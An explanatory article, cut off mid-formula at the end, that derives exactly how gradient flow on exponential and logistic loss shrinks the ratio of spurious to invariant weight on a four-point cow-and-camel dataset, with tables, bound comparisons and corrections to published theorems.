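# Why gradient flow on exponential loss drives the ratio of spurious to invariant weight to zero, and why it does so slowly

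## What is being trained, and which weight ratio goes to zero?

A spurious correlation in machine learning is a link between some property of the input and the correct answer that holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere. A classifier that relies on such a link can look accurate until the data change. One small mathematical model of this problem has a classifier with two inputs, one that always matches the correct label and one that matches it only most of the time. The model can be solved exactly for the weight that training puts on each input. As training continues, the weight on the unreliable input becomes negligible relative to the weight on the reliable one. This happens extremely slowly, and training always stops at some point, so the slowness matters as much as the limit.

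In the usual example, described by Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, an image classifier is trained on photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. Telling green landscapes from beige ones is enough to bring the training error down, so the classifier fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach. Animal shape is the invariant feature because its relation to the label is the same in training and at test. The correlation between background and label may vanish or reverse at test, which makes the background the spurious feature, or shortcut. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past, so the distinction concerns data outside the training set. The distinction can still show up in training if the photographs come from several places, such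 as one country where 80% of the cows are in pastures and another where 90% are, but pooling the pictures hides it.

### The classifier and its training

Write the label as y = +1 for a cow and y = −1 for a camel, and describe each picture by two numbers, x_inv for the shape and x_sp for the background. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results:

f(x) = w_inv x_inv + w_sp x_sp

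The sign of f(x) is the prediction. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number changes no prediction, so once w_inv is positive the decisions depend only on the weight ratio,

β(t) = w_sp(t) / w_inv(t),

where t is training time.

The margin of an example is y f(x), the label times the output. It is positive when the classifier gets the example right. The exponential loss turns all the margins into a single number for training to reduce:

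L(w) = the average of exp(−y f(x)) over the training examples

An example with margin −1 contributes about 2.7 to this average, one with margin 0 contributes 1, and one with margin 3 contributes about 0.05. Once every margin is positive, scaling up the weights lowers the loss further, but no finite weights bring it to zero. Training therefore has no end point, so the question is what the ratio of spurious to invariant weight approaches as training continues.

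Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. Gradient flow is the same procedure with infinitely small steps, so that the weights follow a differential equation:

dw/dt = −∇L(w)

The last definition concerns the place this procedure is heading. A dataset is linearly separable if some weight vector gives every example a positive margin. Usually many vectors do. The max-margin classifier is the shortest one that gives every example a margin of at least 1:

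ŵ = the w with the smallest ‖w‖² such that y f(x) ≥ 1 for every training example

Shrinking the weights while holding the smallest margin at 1 amounts to placing the boundary as far as possible from the nearest example, hence the name. Nothing in the exponential loss mentions this classifier. Even so, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that on any linearly separable dataset gradient descent with small enough steps gives

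w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t),

where the remainder ρ(t) grows at most like ln ln t and for almost all datasets stays bounded. The weights grow forever, and their direction settles on the direction of ŵ.

### The four-point dataset

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, reduce the cow and camel problem to four data points. The invariant feature equals the label, x_inv = y. The spurious feature equals yB with probability p and −yB with probability 1 − p. The alignment rate p is at least one half and below 1, and the feature scale B is the spurious feature's magnitude.

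| Picture | y | x_inv | x_sp | Group | Share within its label | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | +1 | +1 | +B | majority | p | w_inv + B w_sp |
| Cow on sand | +1 | +1 | −B | minority | 1 − p | w_inv − B w_sp |
| Camel on sand | −1 | −1 | −B | majority | p | w_inv + B w_sp |
| Camel on grass | −1 | −1 | +B | minority | 1 − p | w_inv − B w_sp |

The four points have only two different margins, one for each group. The max-margin classifier ŵ is the shortest weight vector that makes both margins at least 1, and we can find it by symmetry. Suppose the weights (a, b) satisfy both constraints. Flipping the sign of b swaps the constraints, so (a, −b) satisfies them too, and so does the midpoint (a, 0), which is shorter unless b is already zero. The shortest vector therefore has zero spurious weight. The constraints then require a to be at least 1, so ŵ = (1, 0).

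This argument doesn't depend on the alignment rate p. A single cow on sand imposes the same constraint as a thousand, so the max-margin classifier is the same at p = 0.6 as at p = 0.99. The argument fails only at p = 1, where the minority group is empty.

### Which way the ratio runs

The theorem of Soudry and colleagues now yields the limit for gradient descent: the invariant weight grows like ln t, while the spurious weight lives entirely in the remainder. For gradient flow the equations have an exact solution, and it gives a sharper statement. As t → ∞, with p above one half,

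w_inv(t) → ∞,  w_sp(t) → w*/B,  β(t) → 0,

where w* = ½ ln(p/(1 − p)) is the half log-odds. In words, the invariant weight grows without bound, the spurious weight levels off at a constant, and the spurious weight divided by the invariant weight tends to zero. At p = 0.9 and B = 1 the constant is about 1.10; at p = 0.99 it is about 2.30. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning*, prove the same limits with B = 1 for any fixed number of spurious features of this kind, starting from small positive weights. They also stress that the ratio is positive at every finite time. It shrinks only like 1/ln t.

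The ratio of spurious to invariant weight, w_sp/w_inv, goes to zero as training time grows, so its inverse, w_inv/w_sp, which sometimes appears in its place, diverges. The inverse goes to zero in a different limit, where the number of spurious features grows while the number of training examples stays fixed. Nagarajan and colleagues show this for the max-margin classifier, with the length of the whole spurious weight vector in place of w_sp.

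If a new picture shows a cow whose background points the wrong way with strength s, then x_inv = y and x_sp = −ys. The margin is w_inv − s w_sp, which is positive exactly when s is below 1/β(t). At a ratio of 0.2, for example, the classifier gets the cow right until the misleading background is five times as strong as the shape signal. This threshold rises without limit as the ratio goes to zero, but a ratio that is merely small leaves the classifier open to errors on backgrounds stronger than any in training. Nagarajan and colleagues study such shifts as well as plain reversals of the training correlation.

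### What earlier explanations assumed

This drew attention mainly because neither of the two existing families of explanations for shortcut learning covered the four-point dataset.

In one family of examples, the invariant feature is noisy. Arjovsky and colleagues give a regression example in which a cause X₁ produces an outcome Y with noise of variance σ², and Y produces X₂ with noise of variance 1. The least-squares prediction of Y gives X₁ the coefficient 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ the coefficient σ²/(σ² + 1). When σ² = 10, the cause gets 1/11 and the spurious variable X₂ gets 10/11. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) likewise simulates invariant features with noise of variance 100 and spurious features with noise of variance 1. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018)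 reports that a standard classifier puts some weight even on pixels that correlate very weakly with the label.

The argument holds when both features are noisy. If each equals the label plus independent Gaussian noise, the most accurate rule on the training distribution is the sign of x_inv/σ_inv² + x_sp/σ_sp², and leaving out the background lowers accuracy. (Nagarajan and colleagues print standard deviations where the calculation gives variances, but their conclusion stands.) As the noise in the invariant feature shrinks to zero, the rule approaches the sign of x_inv alone, and the reason to use the background disappears.

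The other family of explanations appeals to simplicity. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a decision boundary needs to predict the label from it as well as possible. In their datasets, each coordinate alone predicted the label perfectly, but one needed a single cut while the others, where the two classes alternate in five slabs, needed four. The trained networks used only the simple coordinate. Randomizing it across examples reduced the ranking of positive over negative examples to chance, whereas randomizing all the slab coordinates left the ranking perfect. The effect persisted when added noise made the simple coordinate less predictive than the slabs. This account can explain the cow on the beach only if shape is harder to extract than background. In the four-point dataset,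 a single straight cut on x_inv classifies every point correctly.

This gap matters for real data. In Waterbirds, one of the image datasets that Sagawa and colleagues use, the task is to tell water birds from land birds, and the background correlates with the answer. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, which correlates with gender. The bird or the hair determines the label in each case. Yet on CelebA, large networks with zero training error got more than 60% of the worst-affected group wrong at test, even though the training objective gave extra weight to small groups. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) later pointed out that common explanations for this failure assume the shortcut improves prediction on the training distribution, but in tasks like these it adds no information beyond the stable feature.

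### Five conditions for an easy task

Nagarajan and colleagues study only tasks they call "easy-to-learn", in order to find causes of failure that older accounts miss. The definition refers to domains, which are sources of data that each have their own distribution, such as photographs from different countries. It has five conditions, each of which rules out a particular way of failing.

1. The invariant feature predicts the label perfectly in every domain. This removes the noisy-feature explanation. Since the classifiers are linear, it also guarantees that a straight boundary on the invariant feature suffices, which removes the explanation from simplicity.

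2. The invariant feature has the same distribution in every domain. Otherwise a classifier can fail with no help from the background. Suppose the true boundary lies at x_inv = −0.5 but the training examples all sit at 2y or 3y. The max-margin boundary then falls at 0, and a positive test example at −0.4 lands on the wrong side.

3. Within each label, the two features are independent. Once we know that a picture shows a camel, its background tells us nothing further about the camel's shape. Without this condition one could place every cow on the line x_inv + x_sp = 1 and every camel on the line x_inv + x_sp = −1. The max-margin boundary would run parallel to those lines and weight both features equally, although shape alone would do.

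4. In training, the spurious feature is a single number with two possible values, +B and −B, like grass and sand. This keeps out tasks where many weak spurious features add up to a strong one, and tasks that depend on a carefully constructed continuous feature.

5. The input presents the two features as separate coordinates. Suppose instead that the classifier receives x_inv and the sum x_inv + x_sp, with x_inv = y and x_sp equal to 0.5 or −0.5. The sum always has the same sign as the label, so it looks like a second reliable feature. Solving for the max-margin classifier gives weights of 0.8 and 0.4, and the background enters with weight 0.4 however weak its correlation with the label. A plain rotation of the coordinates, by contrast, would do no harm, because gradient descent and the max-margin classifier do not depend on the choice of axes.

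The four-point dataset meets all five conditions, provided that only the background's distribution changes at test. Its max-margin classifier has no spurious weight, but when p is above one half, a classifier trained on it for any finite time does. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this to statistical skew, which means that the majority group having more examples is enough to cause it. On other data, the max-margin classifier itself can have spurious weight. One cause is what they call geometric skew, where the invariant feature separates the minority group more easily than it separates the whole dataset. Puli and colleagues show that it also happens when enough coordinates of pure noise are added to the four points and the shortcut has a large enough scale.

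## What are the two weights at each moment of training?

For the four-point dataset, we can write a formula for the two weights at every moment of training. We set the feature scale B to 1 and start both weights at zero. The equations for the weights are coupled, so we solve for the two margins instead, whose equations are independent of each other and can each be solved in a line or two.

### From two weights to two margins

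With B = 1 the majority margin is w_inv + w_sp and the minority margin is w_inv − w_sp, so the exponential loss is

L = p exp(−(w_inv + w_sp)) + (1 − p) exp(−(w_inv − w_sp))

Gradient flow then gives

dw_inv/dt = p exp(−(w_inv + w_sp)) + (1 − p) exp(−(w_inv − w_sp))

dw_sp/dt = p exp(−(w_inv + w_sp)) − (1 − p) exp(−(w_inv − w_sp))

The same two terms appear on both right-hand sides, so adding the equations cancels the minority term and subtracting them cancels the majority term. Write a for the majority margin w_inv + w_sp and b for the minority margin w_inv − w_sp. Then

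da/dt = 2p exp(−a)

db/dt = 2(1 − p) exp(−b)

and each equation has a single unknown. (In the derivation by Nagarajan and colleagues the exponent of the second equation has a plus sign where it needs a minus, a misprint that does not affect their solution.) This separation depends on B = 1. A majority example pushes the weights along the direction (1, B) and a minority example along (1, −B), and those directions are at right angles only when B = 1. In that case a push from one group leaves the other group's margin where it was.

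To solve for a, multiply both sides of its equation by exp(a). The left side becomes the rate of change of exp(a), so exp(a) grows at the constant rate 2p. It starts at exp(0) = 1 and has reached 1 + 2pt at time t. The same steps work for b, and taking logarithms gives

w_inv + w_sp = ln(1 + 2pt)

w_inv − w_sp = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

Half the sum of these is the invariant weight and half the difference is the spurious weight:

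w_inv(t) = ½ [ln(1 + 2pt) + ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

w_sp(t) = ½ [ln(1 + 2pt) − ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

Soudry and colleagues solve the same kind of equation for a dataset with one training point, where the weight at time t is ln(t + exp(w(0))). Each margin in the four-point dataset follows this curve at its own speed. At p = 0.9, the majority margin moves along it nine times as fast as the minority margin. The formula also covers other starting weights if the 1 inside each logarithm is replaced by the exponential of that group's starting margin. This changes the early part of training but neither limit, since the terms in t eventually outgrow any constant.

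At p = ½, the two logarithms are equal and the spurious weight stays at zero. At p = 1, the minority logarithm is zero, so the two weights are always equal and their ratio is 1, as expected when the data give no way to tell the features apart. For p between ½ and 1, the difference between the two logarithms approaches ln(p/(1 − p)), so the spurious weight levels off at the half log-odds w*, where the two groups' contributions to its gradient cancel.

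### The ratio from start to finish

Dividing one weight by the other, and merging each pair of logarithms into one, gives

β(t) = ln[(1 + 2pt) / (1 + 2(1 − p)t)] / ln[(1 + 2pt)(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

At t = 0 both weights are zero, so their ratio is undefined. Just after the start, ln(1 + x) is close to x, so the ratio is close to (2pt − 2(1 − p)t)/(2t), which is 2p − 1. At p = 0.9 the spurious weight therefore starts at about 80% of the invariant weight.

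From there the ratio only falls. To see this, let r = b/a be the minority margin as a fraction of the majority margin. Then β = (1 − r)/(1 + r), which goes down whenever r goes up. Differentiating r and clearing denominators shows that r goes up exactly when g(2pt) is larger than g(2(1 − p)t), where

g(u) = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

The derivative of g is (u − ln(1 + u))/u², which is positive for every positive u, so g is increasing. Since 2pt exceeds 2(1 − p)t whenever p is above one half, r rises and β falls at every moment. Nagarajan and colleagues prove the same result with an equivalent function.

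At late times the 1s inside the logarithms stop mattering. The spurious weight is then close to w* and the invariant weight close to ln t + ½ ln(4p(1 − p)), which gives

β(t) ≈ w* / (ln t + ½ ln(4p(1 − p)))

The approximation is accurate once 2(1 − p)t is large, which means the minority margin has had time to grow. At p = 0.9 and t = 100, the approximation gives 0.268, while the exact value is 0.261. By t = 10⁴, the two agree to three decimals.

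| t | w_inv at p = 0.9 | w_sp at p = 0.9 | β at p = 0.9 | β at p = 0.99 | β at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| just after 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.077 |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.044 |
| 10⁴ | 8.70 | 1.10 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.022 |
| 10⁶ | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.083 | 0.19 | 0.015 |

At p = 0.9, the spurious weight has nearly finished growing by t = 100. After that, the ratio falls because the invariant weight keeps growing, by about 2.3 each time t increases tenfold. The ratio falls much more slowly when the spurious correlation is stronger. Training at p = 0.99 takes a million units of time to reach the ratio that training at p = 0.9 reaches at roughly t = 560.

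We can turn the late-time formula around to ask how long a given small ratio takes:

t ≈ exp(w*/β) / (2√(p(1 − p)))

At p = 0.9, t is about 10⁵ for β = 0.1 and about 6 × 10⁹ for β = 0.05. For β = 0.01, the exponent w*/β is 109.9 and t is about 8.6 × 10⁴⁷. With β still at 0.01, t is about 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ at p = 0.99, and even at p = 0.6, a weak correlation, it is more than 600 million.

The training loss gives no hint of this. Substituting the solution into L gives

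L(t) = p/(1 + 2pt) + (1 − p)/(1 + 2(1 − p)t),

which is close to 1/t at late times. At t = 10⁴ and p = 0.9 the loss is down to 0.0001 while the spurious weight is still an eighth of the invariant weight, an instance of the contrast that *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (2026) describes for separable data in general.

### How much training is one unit of time?

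Gradient descent with a small learning rate η reaches time t after about t/η steps. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 2,048 examples from the four-point distribution, with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 32. One pass over the data takes 64 steps, or 0.064 units of time. A hundred passes reach only t = 6.4, and reaching t = 10⁴ would take more than 150,000 passes.

They plotted w_sp divided by the length of the weight vector, which equals β/√(1 + β²) and is close to β when β is small. Even after long training, the curves seemed to stagnate at a level that was higher for larger p, although in theory they should go to zero. The exact solution explains both observations. The curves were still falling, but too slowly to see, and their height at any late time is nearly proportional to w*, which increases with p. The general convergence theorem gives only the 1/ln t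 part, not the dependence on p.

Rounding can also stop a run early. In single precision, a common number format in machine learning, neighbouring numbers between 4 and 8 are about 5 × 10⁻⁷ apart. With a learning rate of 0.001, each full-batch step adds about 0.001/t to the invariant weight. Near t = 4,000 that increment falls below half the gap, so the computer rounds it away. At p = 0.9 the ratio would freeze at about 0.14, however long the program ran.

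All of this assumes steps small enough for gradient descent to follow the flow closely. In *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent*, Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026) analyse steps so large that, on symmetric data, the weights at first oscillate around the max-margin direction.

### The published bounds

Nagarajan and colleagues give the closed form as a step towards a pair of bounds, their Theorem 5. For B = 1 and zero starting weights it states that

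ln((1 + 2p)/(3 − 2p)) / ln(1 + 3 max(t, 1)) ≤ β(t) ≤ ln(p/(1 − p)) / ln(1 + 2t)

Here is how the bounds compare with the exact curve at p = 0.9:

| t | Lower bound | Exact β | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| 10⁴ | 0.082 | 0.126 | 0.222 |
| 10⁶ | 0.057 | 0.083 | 0.151 |

The upper bound is too high by a factor of 1.8 at t = 10⁶, and the factor tends to 2. Twice the invariant weight is exactly ln(1 + 2t + 4p(1 − p)t²), but the proof replaces this with the smaller ln(1 + 2t). Dropping the t² term halves the logarithm at late times and so doubles the bound. To estimate how much spurious weight remains after a long run, one can therefore halve the bound or use the exact formula, which is hardly longer.

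The lower bound has a different weakness. It substantially understates the effect of a very strong correlation, because its numerator never exceeds ln 3, about 1.10, whereas w* grows without limit as p approaches 1. At p = 0.99, the bound tends to less than half of the true ratio.

Its printed proof also has a gap. The step that bounds twice the invariant weight by ln(1 + 3t) has t where the correct expression has t², and with the square restored the inequality fails at late times. The bound on β is still true and can be proved another way. The invariant weight is never more than ln(1 + t), because the geometric mean of 1 + 2pt and 1 + 2(1 − p)t cannot exceed their arithmetic mean. For t of at least 1, the spurious weight is at least 2t/(1 + t) times its value at t = 1, because it equals the inverse hyperbolic tangent of (2p − 1)t/(1 + t), which is convex over this range. The bound then follows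 if t ln(1 + 3t) is at least (1 + t) ln(1 + t), which is true because the two sides are equal at t = 1 and the left side grows faster from there. For t below 1, the bound holds because β is falling.

### Logistic loss

Practitioners more often minimise the logistic loss, the average of ln(1 + exp(−y f(x))). It is almost the same as the exponential loss for large positive margins, but its gradient is noticeably smaller when margins are small. An example with margin m contributes to the gradient in proportion to 1/(1 + exp(m)) instead of exp(−m), so at zero weights each contribution is half as large.

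The same adding and subtracting separates the equations. For the majority margin,

da/dt = 2p / (1 + exp(a)).

Multiplying by 1 + exp(a) and integrating from a = 0 gives

a + exp(a) = 2pt + 1

and likewise, for the minority margin,

b + exp(b) = 2(1 − p)t + 1.

These equations have no solution for a and b in elementary functions, but each left side increases with its variable, so there is exactly one solution at each t, and a few lines of code can find it. In terms of the Wright omega function ω(z), defined by ω + ln ω = z, exp(a) is ω(2pt + 1). The only difference from the exponential loss is the extra a on the left, which becomes negligible next to exp(a) as the margin grows, so the late-time formula for β is the same for both losses.

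With logistic loss at p = 0.9, the ratio also starts at 0.80 but falls more slowly at first. It is 0.76, 0.56 and 0.28 at t = 1, 10 and 100, compared with 0.70, 0.46 and 0.26 for exponential loss. By t = 10⁴ both ratios are 0.126. In the experiment with 2,048 examples, which used logistic loss, a hundred passes at p = 0.9 would leave the ratio at about 0.62.

The one qualitative difference is that the spurious weight slightly overshoots w* under logistic loss, whereas under exponential loss it climbs towards w* and never crosses it. At p = 0.9, the logistic weight is 1.137 at t = 100, above the limit of 1.099, and then drifts back down. Under logistic loss, the spurious weight stops growing when p/(1 + exp(a)) equals (1 − p)/(1 + exp(b)). At p = 0.9 this gives exp(a) = 9 exp(b) + 8, and the extra 8 makes the gap between the margins slightly larger than ln 9 whenever the margins are finite.

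The overshoot matters for Theorem 6, the logistic counterpart of Theorem 5. For B = 1 and sufficiently large t, the printed upper bound on β is

½ ln((1 − p)/p) / ln(0.5t + 1).

This bound cannot be right, because when p is above one half, the fraction (1 − p)/p is below 1 and its logarithm is negative, so the bound requires a positive ratio to be less than a negative number. Nagarajan and colleagues inverted the fraction when they divided one of the two logistic equations by the other, and the error carries into the theorem.

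Inverting the fraction improves the bound but does not fully correct it. At p = 0.9, the corrected bound still fails at t = 100, where it is 0.279 and the true ratio is 0.282, but it holds later on. For p above about 0.93, it fails at all sufficiently late times. At p = 0.99 and t = 10⁶, it gives 0.175, while the true ratio is 0.188. These failures come from the proof's lower bound on the invariant weight, ln(0.5t + 1), which applies the majority group's speed to both groups. When the minority is very small, its margin lags so far behind that the invariant weight, which is the average of the two margins, falls below that value. The limit still holds because it follows directly from the equations for a and b.

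### When the leftover weight causes errors

With B = 1, the minority margin is ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t). This is positive for every t above zero, so the classifier gets every training example right as soon as training begins. It also gets every example right in a test set where all the backgrounds are reversed but no stronger than in training, because they are all minority examples. This holds even at p = 0.99 and t = 1, when the two weights are almost equal and the minority margin is only 0.02.

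Moving a cow from grass to sand reverses the background feature and lowers the margin from w_inv + w_sp to w_inv − w_sp, a loss of 2w_sp. At p = 0.9 that loss never exceeds 2.2, while at t = 10⁴ the cow on grass has a margin of 9.8. The model would misclassify the cow only if the background were both reversed and stronger than in training.

Suppose the test background points the wrong way with s times its training strength. At p = 0.9 and t = 10⁴, the margin is 8.70 − 1.10s. It is 7.6 at s = 1 and 3.2 at s = 5, and it reaches zero at s = 1/β ≈ 7.9. All reversed examples have the same margin, so if every test background is reversed, accuracy falls from 100% to 0% as s passes 1/β.

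The threshold rises as slowly as the ratio falls. At p = 0.9 it is 1.4, 2.2, 3.8, 7.9 and 12.1 at t = 1, 10, 100, 10⁴ and 10⁶. At p = 0.99 it is 1.04, 1.13, 1.5, 3.3 and 5.3 at the same times, so at t = 100 a reversed background 1.5 times as strong as in training is nearly enough to flip the answer. A faint shape can also flip it. If the background is reversed at its usual strength and the cow is partly hidden, the classifier fails once the shape signal drops below a fraction β of its training value.

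Nagarajan and colleagues remark that how much the classifier relies on the spurious feature determines its vulnerability to both plain reversals and stretched backgrounds. In the four-point dataset, a plain reversal produces no errors when B = 1, but this depends on the feature scale. For general B, the minority margin just after training starts changes at the rate 1 − (2p − 1)B², which is negative when B is larger than 1/√(2p − 1), or 1.12 at p = 0.9. A background only slightly stronger than the shape can therefore make the classifier get every cow on sand wrong early in training, including those in the training set.

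## Why does the spurious weight stop growing while the invariant weight does not?

Every training example pushes the invariant weight up, so it never stops growing. Majority examples push the spurious weight up while minority examples push it down, so it levels off where the two cancel. This holds at any feature scale B, including scales at which the classifier misclassifies every cow on sand early in training.

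### How the pushes balance

Under gradient flow on the exponential loss, each example pushes the weights with strength exp(−margin). Majority examples push along (1, B) and minority examples along (1, −B).

Write v for B w_sp, the amount that the background adds to a majority example's margin and takes away from a minority example's. Then

dw_inv/dt = p exp(−w_inv − v) + (1 − p) exp(−w_inv + v)

dw_sp/dt = B [p exp(−w_inv − v) − (1 − p) exp(−w_inv + v)]

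The right-hand side of the first equation is the loss, so the invariant weight grows at a rate equal to the loss. No finite weights bring the loss to zero, so the invariant weight never stops growing. Soudry and colleagues extend this argument to any linearly separable dataset. Every example pushes the weights partly along any vector that separates the data, so the pushes cannot cancel at finite weights.

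At the start, all margins are zero and every example has equal weight in the gradient. The invariant weight grows at rate 1, and the spurious weight grows at rate B(2p − 1), which is positive because the majority outnumbers the minority. Nagarajan and colleagues say that gradient descent "absorbs" the spurious correlation at this step.

As v grows, it multiplies each majority example's push by exp(−v) and each minority example's push by exp(v). The invariant weight shrinks all the pushes by the same factor, exp(−w_inv), so it has no effect on the balance between the groups. Their pushes on the spurious weight cancel when

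p exp(−v) = (1 − p) exp(v),

which gives v = w*, the half log-odds.

With p = 0.9, nine of ten cows are on grass and one is on sand, and the half log-odds is ln 3. When v reaches ln 3, each cow on grass contributes a third as much to the gradient on v as it would without the background's contribution, and the cow on sand contributes three times as much. Nine contributions of one third add up to three, so the cow on sand exactly offsets the nine on grass.

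The exact solution for B = 1 shows how quickly the groups approach this balance at p = 0.9:

| t | Majority push | Minority push | Speed of w_inv (sum) | Speed of w_sp (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.321 | 0.083 | 0.405 | 0.238 |
| 10 | 0.0474 | 0.0333 | 0.0807 | 0.0140 |
| 100 | 0.00497 | 0.00476 | 0.00973 | 0.00021 |

The majority's and the minority's pushes both shrink, because the growing invariant weight raises both margins, but the minority's shrinks more slowly. The minority's push is a ninth of the majority's at the start and 96% of it by t = 100. At that point the spurious weight is moving at only 2% of the speed of the invariant weight.

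### The path of the two weights

For general B we have no formula for the weights in time as simple as the one for B = 1. We can, however, find the path they follow, meaning the value of v at each value of w_inv. Since v = B w_sp, its speed is B times that of w_sp. Dividing it by the speed of w_inv removes time from the problem, and the common factor exp(−w_inv) cancels:

dv/dw_inv = B² [p exp(−v) − (1 − p) exp(v)] / [p exp(−v) + (1 − p) exp(v)]

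The definition of w* lets us write p as √(p(1 − p)) exp(w*) and 1 − p as √(p(1 − p)) exp(−w*). The square roots cancel too, and the fraction becomes a hyperbolic tangent, tanh(x) = (exp(x) − exp(−x))/(exp(x) + exp(−x)):

dv/dw_inv = B² tanh(w* − v)

Here w* − v is how far v still has to go. Its hyperbolic tangent is the imbalance between the groups, which is the difference between their pushes divided by the sum. This imbalance equals 2p − 1 at the start and falls to zero as v approaches w*. The feature scale appears squared because a larger feature value makes each example push the spurious weight harder and makes each unit of that weight contribute more to the output.

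To solve the equation, let g = w* − v, so that dg/dw_inv = −B² tanh(g). Dividing both sides by tanh(g) turns the left side into the rate of change of ln sinh(g), where sinh(x) = (exp(x) − exp(−x))/2. That logarithm falls at the constant rate B². Starting from v = 0 at w_inv = 0, we get

sinh(w* − v) = sinh(w*) exp(−B² w_inv)

The constant sinh(w*) equals (2p − 1)/(2√(p(1 − p))), which is 1.33 at p = 0.9 and 4.92 at p = 0.99. When the distance between v and w* is small, its hyperbolic sine nearly equals the distance, so the distance shrinks exponentially as the invariant weight grows. It is never zero at a finite w_inv, so v approaches w* from below without crossing it. Nagarajan and colleagues prove the same upper bound on v from the sign of the gradient.

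At B = 1 the path should agree with the exact solution, in which

exp(w_inv) = √((1 + 2pt)(1 + 2(1 − p)t))

exp(2w_sp) = (1 + 2pt)/(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

Substituting the second expression into sinh(w* − w_sp), and using the first to simplify, gives

[p(1 + 2(1 − p)t) − (1 − p)(1 + 2pt)] / [2√(p(1 − p)) exp(w_inv)]

The terms in t cancel in the numerator and leave 2p − 1. The result is sinh(w*) exp(−w_inv), as the path equation requires.

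When the spurious feature is weak, the ratio β can appear to have settled at a positive value while it is still falling toward zero. The invariant weight grows roughly like ln t, so exp(−B² w_inv) falls roughly like t^(−B²). At B = 0.1 the exponent is −0.01, and halving this factor takes about 10³⁰ times as long. With B = 0.1 and p = 0.9, β starts at B(2p − 1) = 0.08 and is still about 0.078 at t = 10⁶, when the spurious weight is only a tenth of the way to its limit.

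### When the background comes first

With a strong spurious feature, by contrast, the minority margin, w_inv − v, can turn negative as soon as training starts. The path leaves the origin with slope B²(2p − 1) and flattens steadily as v approaches w*. If the initial slope is at most 1, v never exceeds w_inv. Otherwise, v exceeds w_inv from the start, and w_inv later overtakes it exactly once.

Until then, the classifier makes the same predictions as one that uses only the background. Its training accuracy is p, and its accuracy on a test set with every background reversed is zero.

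How long does this last? When B is large, v gets close to w* while the invariant weight has barely moved, because exp(−B² w_inv) is already tiny once w_inv is a few times 1/B². From then on p exp(−v) + (1 − p) exp(v) stays at 2√(p(1 − p)), and the equation for the invariant weight becomes

dw_inv/dt = 2√(p(1 − p)) exp(−w_inv)

Its solution from zero is exp(w_inv) = 1 + 2√(p(1 − p)) t. The minority margin turns positive when w_inv reaches w*, that is, when exp(w_inv) = √(p/(1 − p)). Solving for the time gives

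t = (√(p/(1 − p)) − 1) / (2√(p(1 − p)))

At p = 0.9 this is (3 − 1)/0.6, or about 3.3. At p = 0.99 it is (9.95 − 1)/0.199, or about 45. When the minority is very small, the formula is close to 1/(2(1 − p)), so a minority one tenth the size takes about ten times as long to classify correctly. At the learning rate and batch size that Nagarajan and colleagues used, 45 units of time are about 700 passes over the data.

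The feature scale doesn't have to be very large for these figures to apply. When we follow the path numerically at B = 2, the minority margin turns positive at t = 3.1 for p = 0.9 and at t = 43 for p = 0.99. For p = 0.9, the margin first falls to about −0.43 by t = 0.7, when each minority example contributes about one and a half times as much to the gradient as it did at the start.

A theorem about neural networks in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) has a condition of the same form. It applies when a network's output is nearly linear in its weights (the neural tangent kernel regime). If the strength of the spurious feature times 2p − 1 exceeds the strength of the invariant one, then for some initial period the expected margin is positive for every majority example and negative for every minority example. In the four-point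 dataset, the two strengths correspond to B² and 1. The theorem guarantees that this period exists but does not specify its length. Fazla and Hashemi warn that many methods for picking out informative training examples rank them by their loss, which early in training mostly reflects whether the background matches the label. An ordinary cow on sand would therefore count as a hard example.

### Why half the log-odds?

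Because the invariant feature equals the label in every example, the loss splits into a product, a form that Park and colleagues also use:

L = exp(−w_inv) × [p exp(−v) + (1 − p) exp(v)]

The second factor is the loss of a classifier that uses only the background. The spurious contribution v therefore levels off at the same value it would reach if the pictures contained no animals.

That value has a standard statistical meaning. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2000), in *Additive Logistic Regression*, show that the function F(x) with the lowest expected exponential loss is half the log-odds of the label given x:

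F(x) = ½ ln(P(y = 1 | x) / P(y = −1 | x))

If x is only the background and cows and camels are equally common, a picture with grass shows a cow with probability p. The best output is then w* on grass and −w* on sand.

The same number appears in AdaBoost, a method that builds a classifier by adding simple rules one at a time. After each addition it gives more importance to the examples that the new rule got wrong. Friedman and colleagues show that AdaBoost in effect minimises exponential loss, and that a rule with error rate err should get the coefficient

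½ ln((1 − err)/err)

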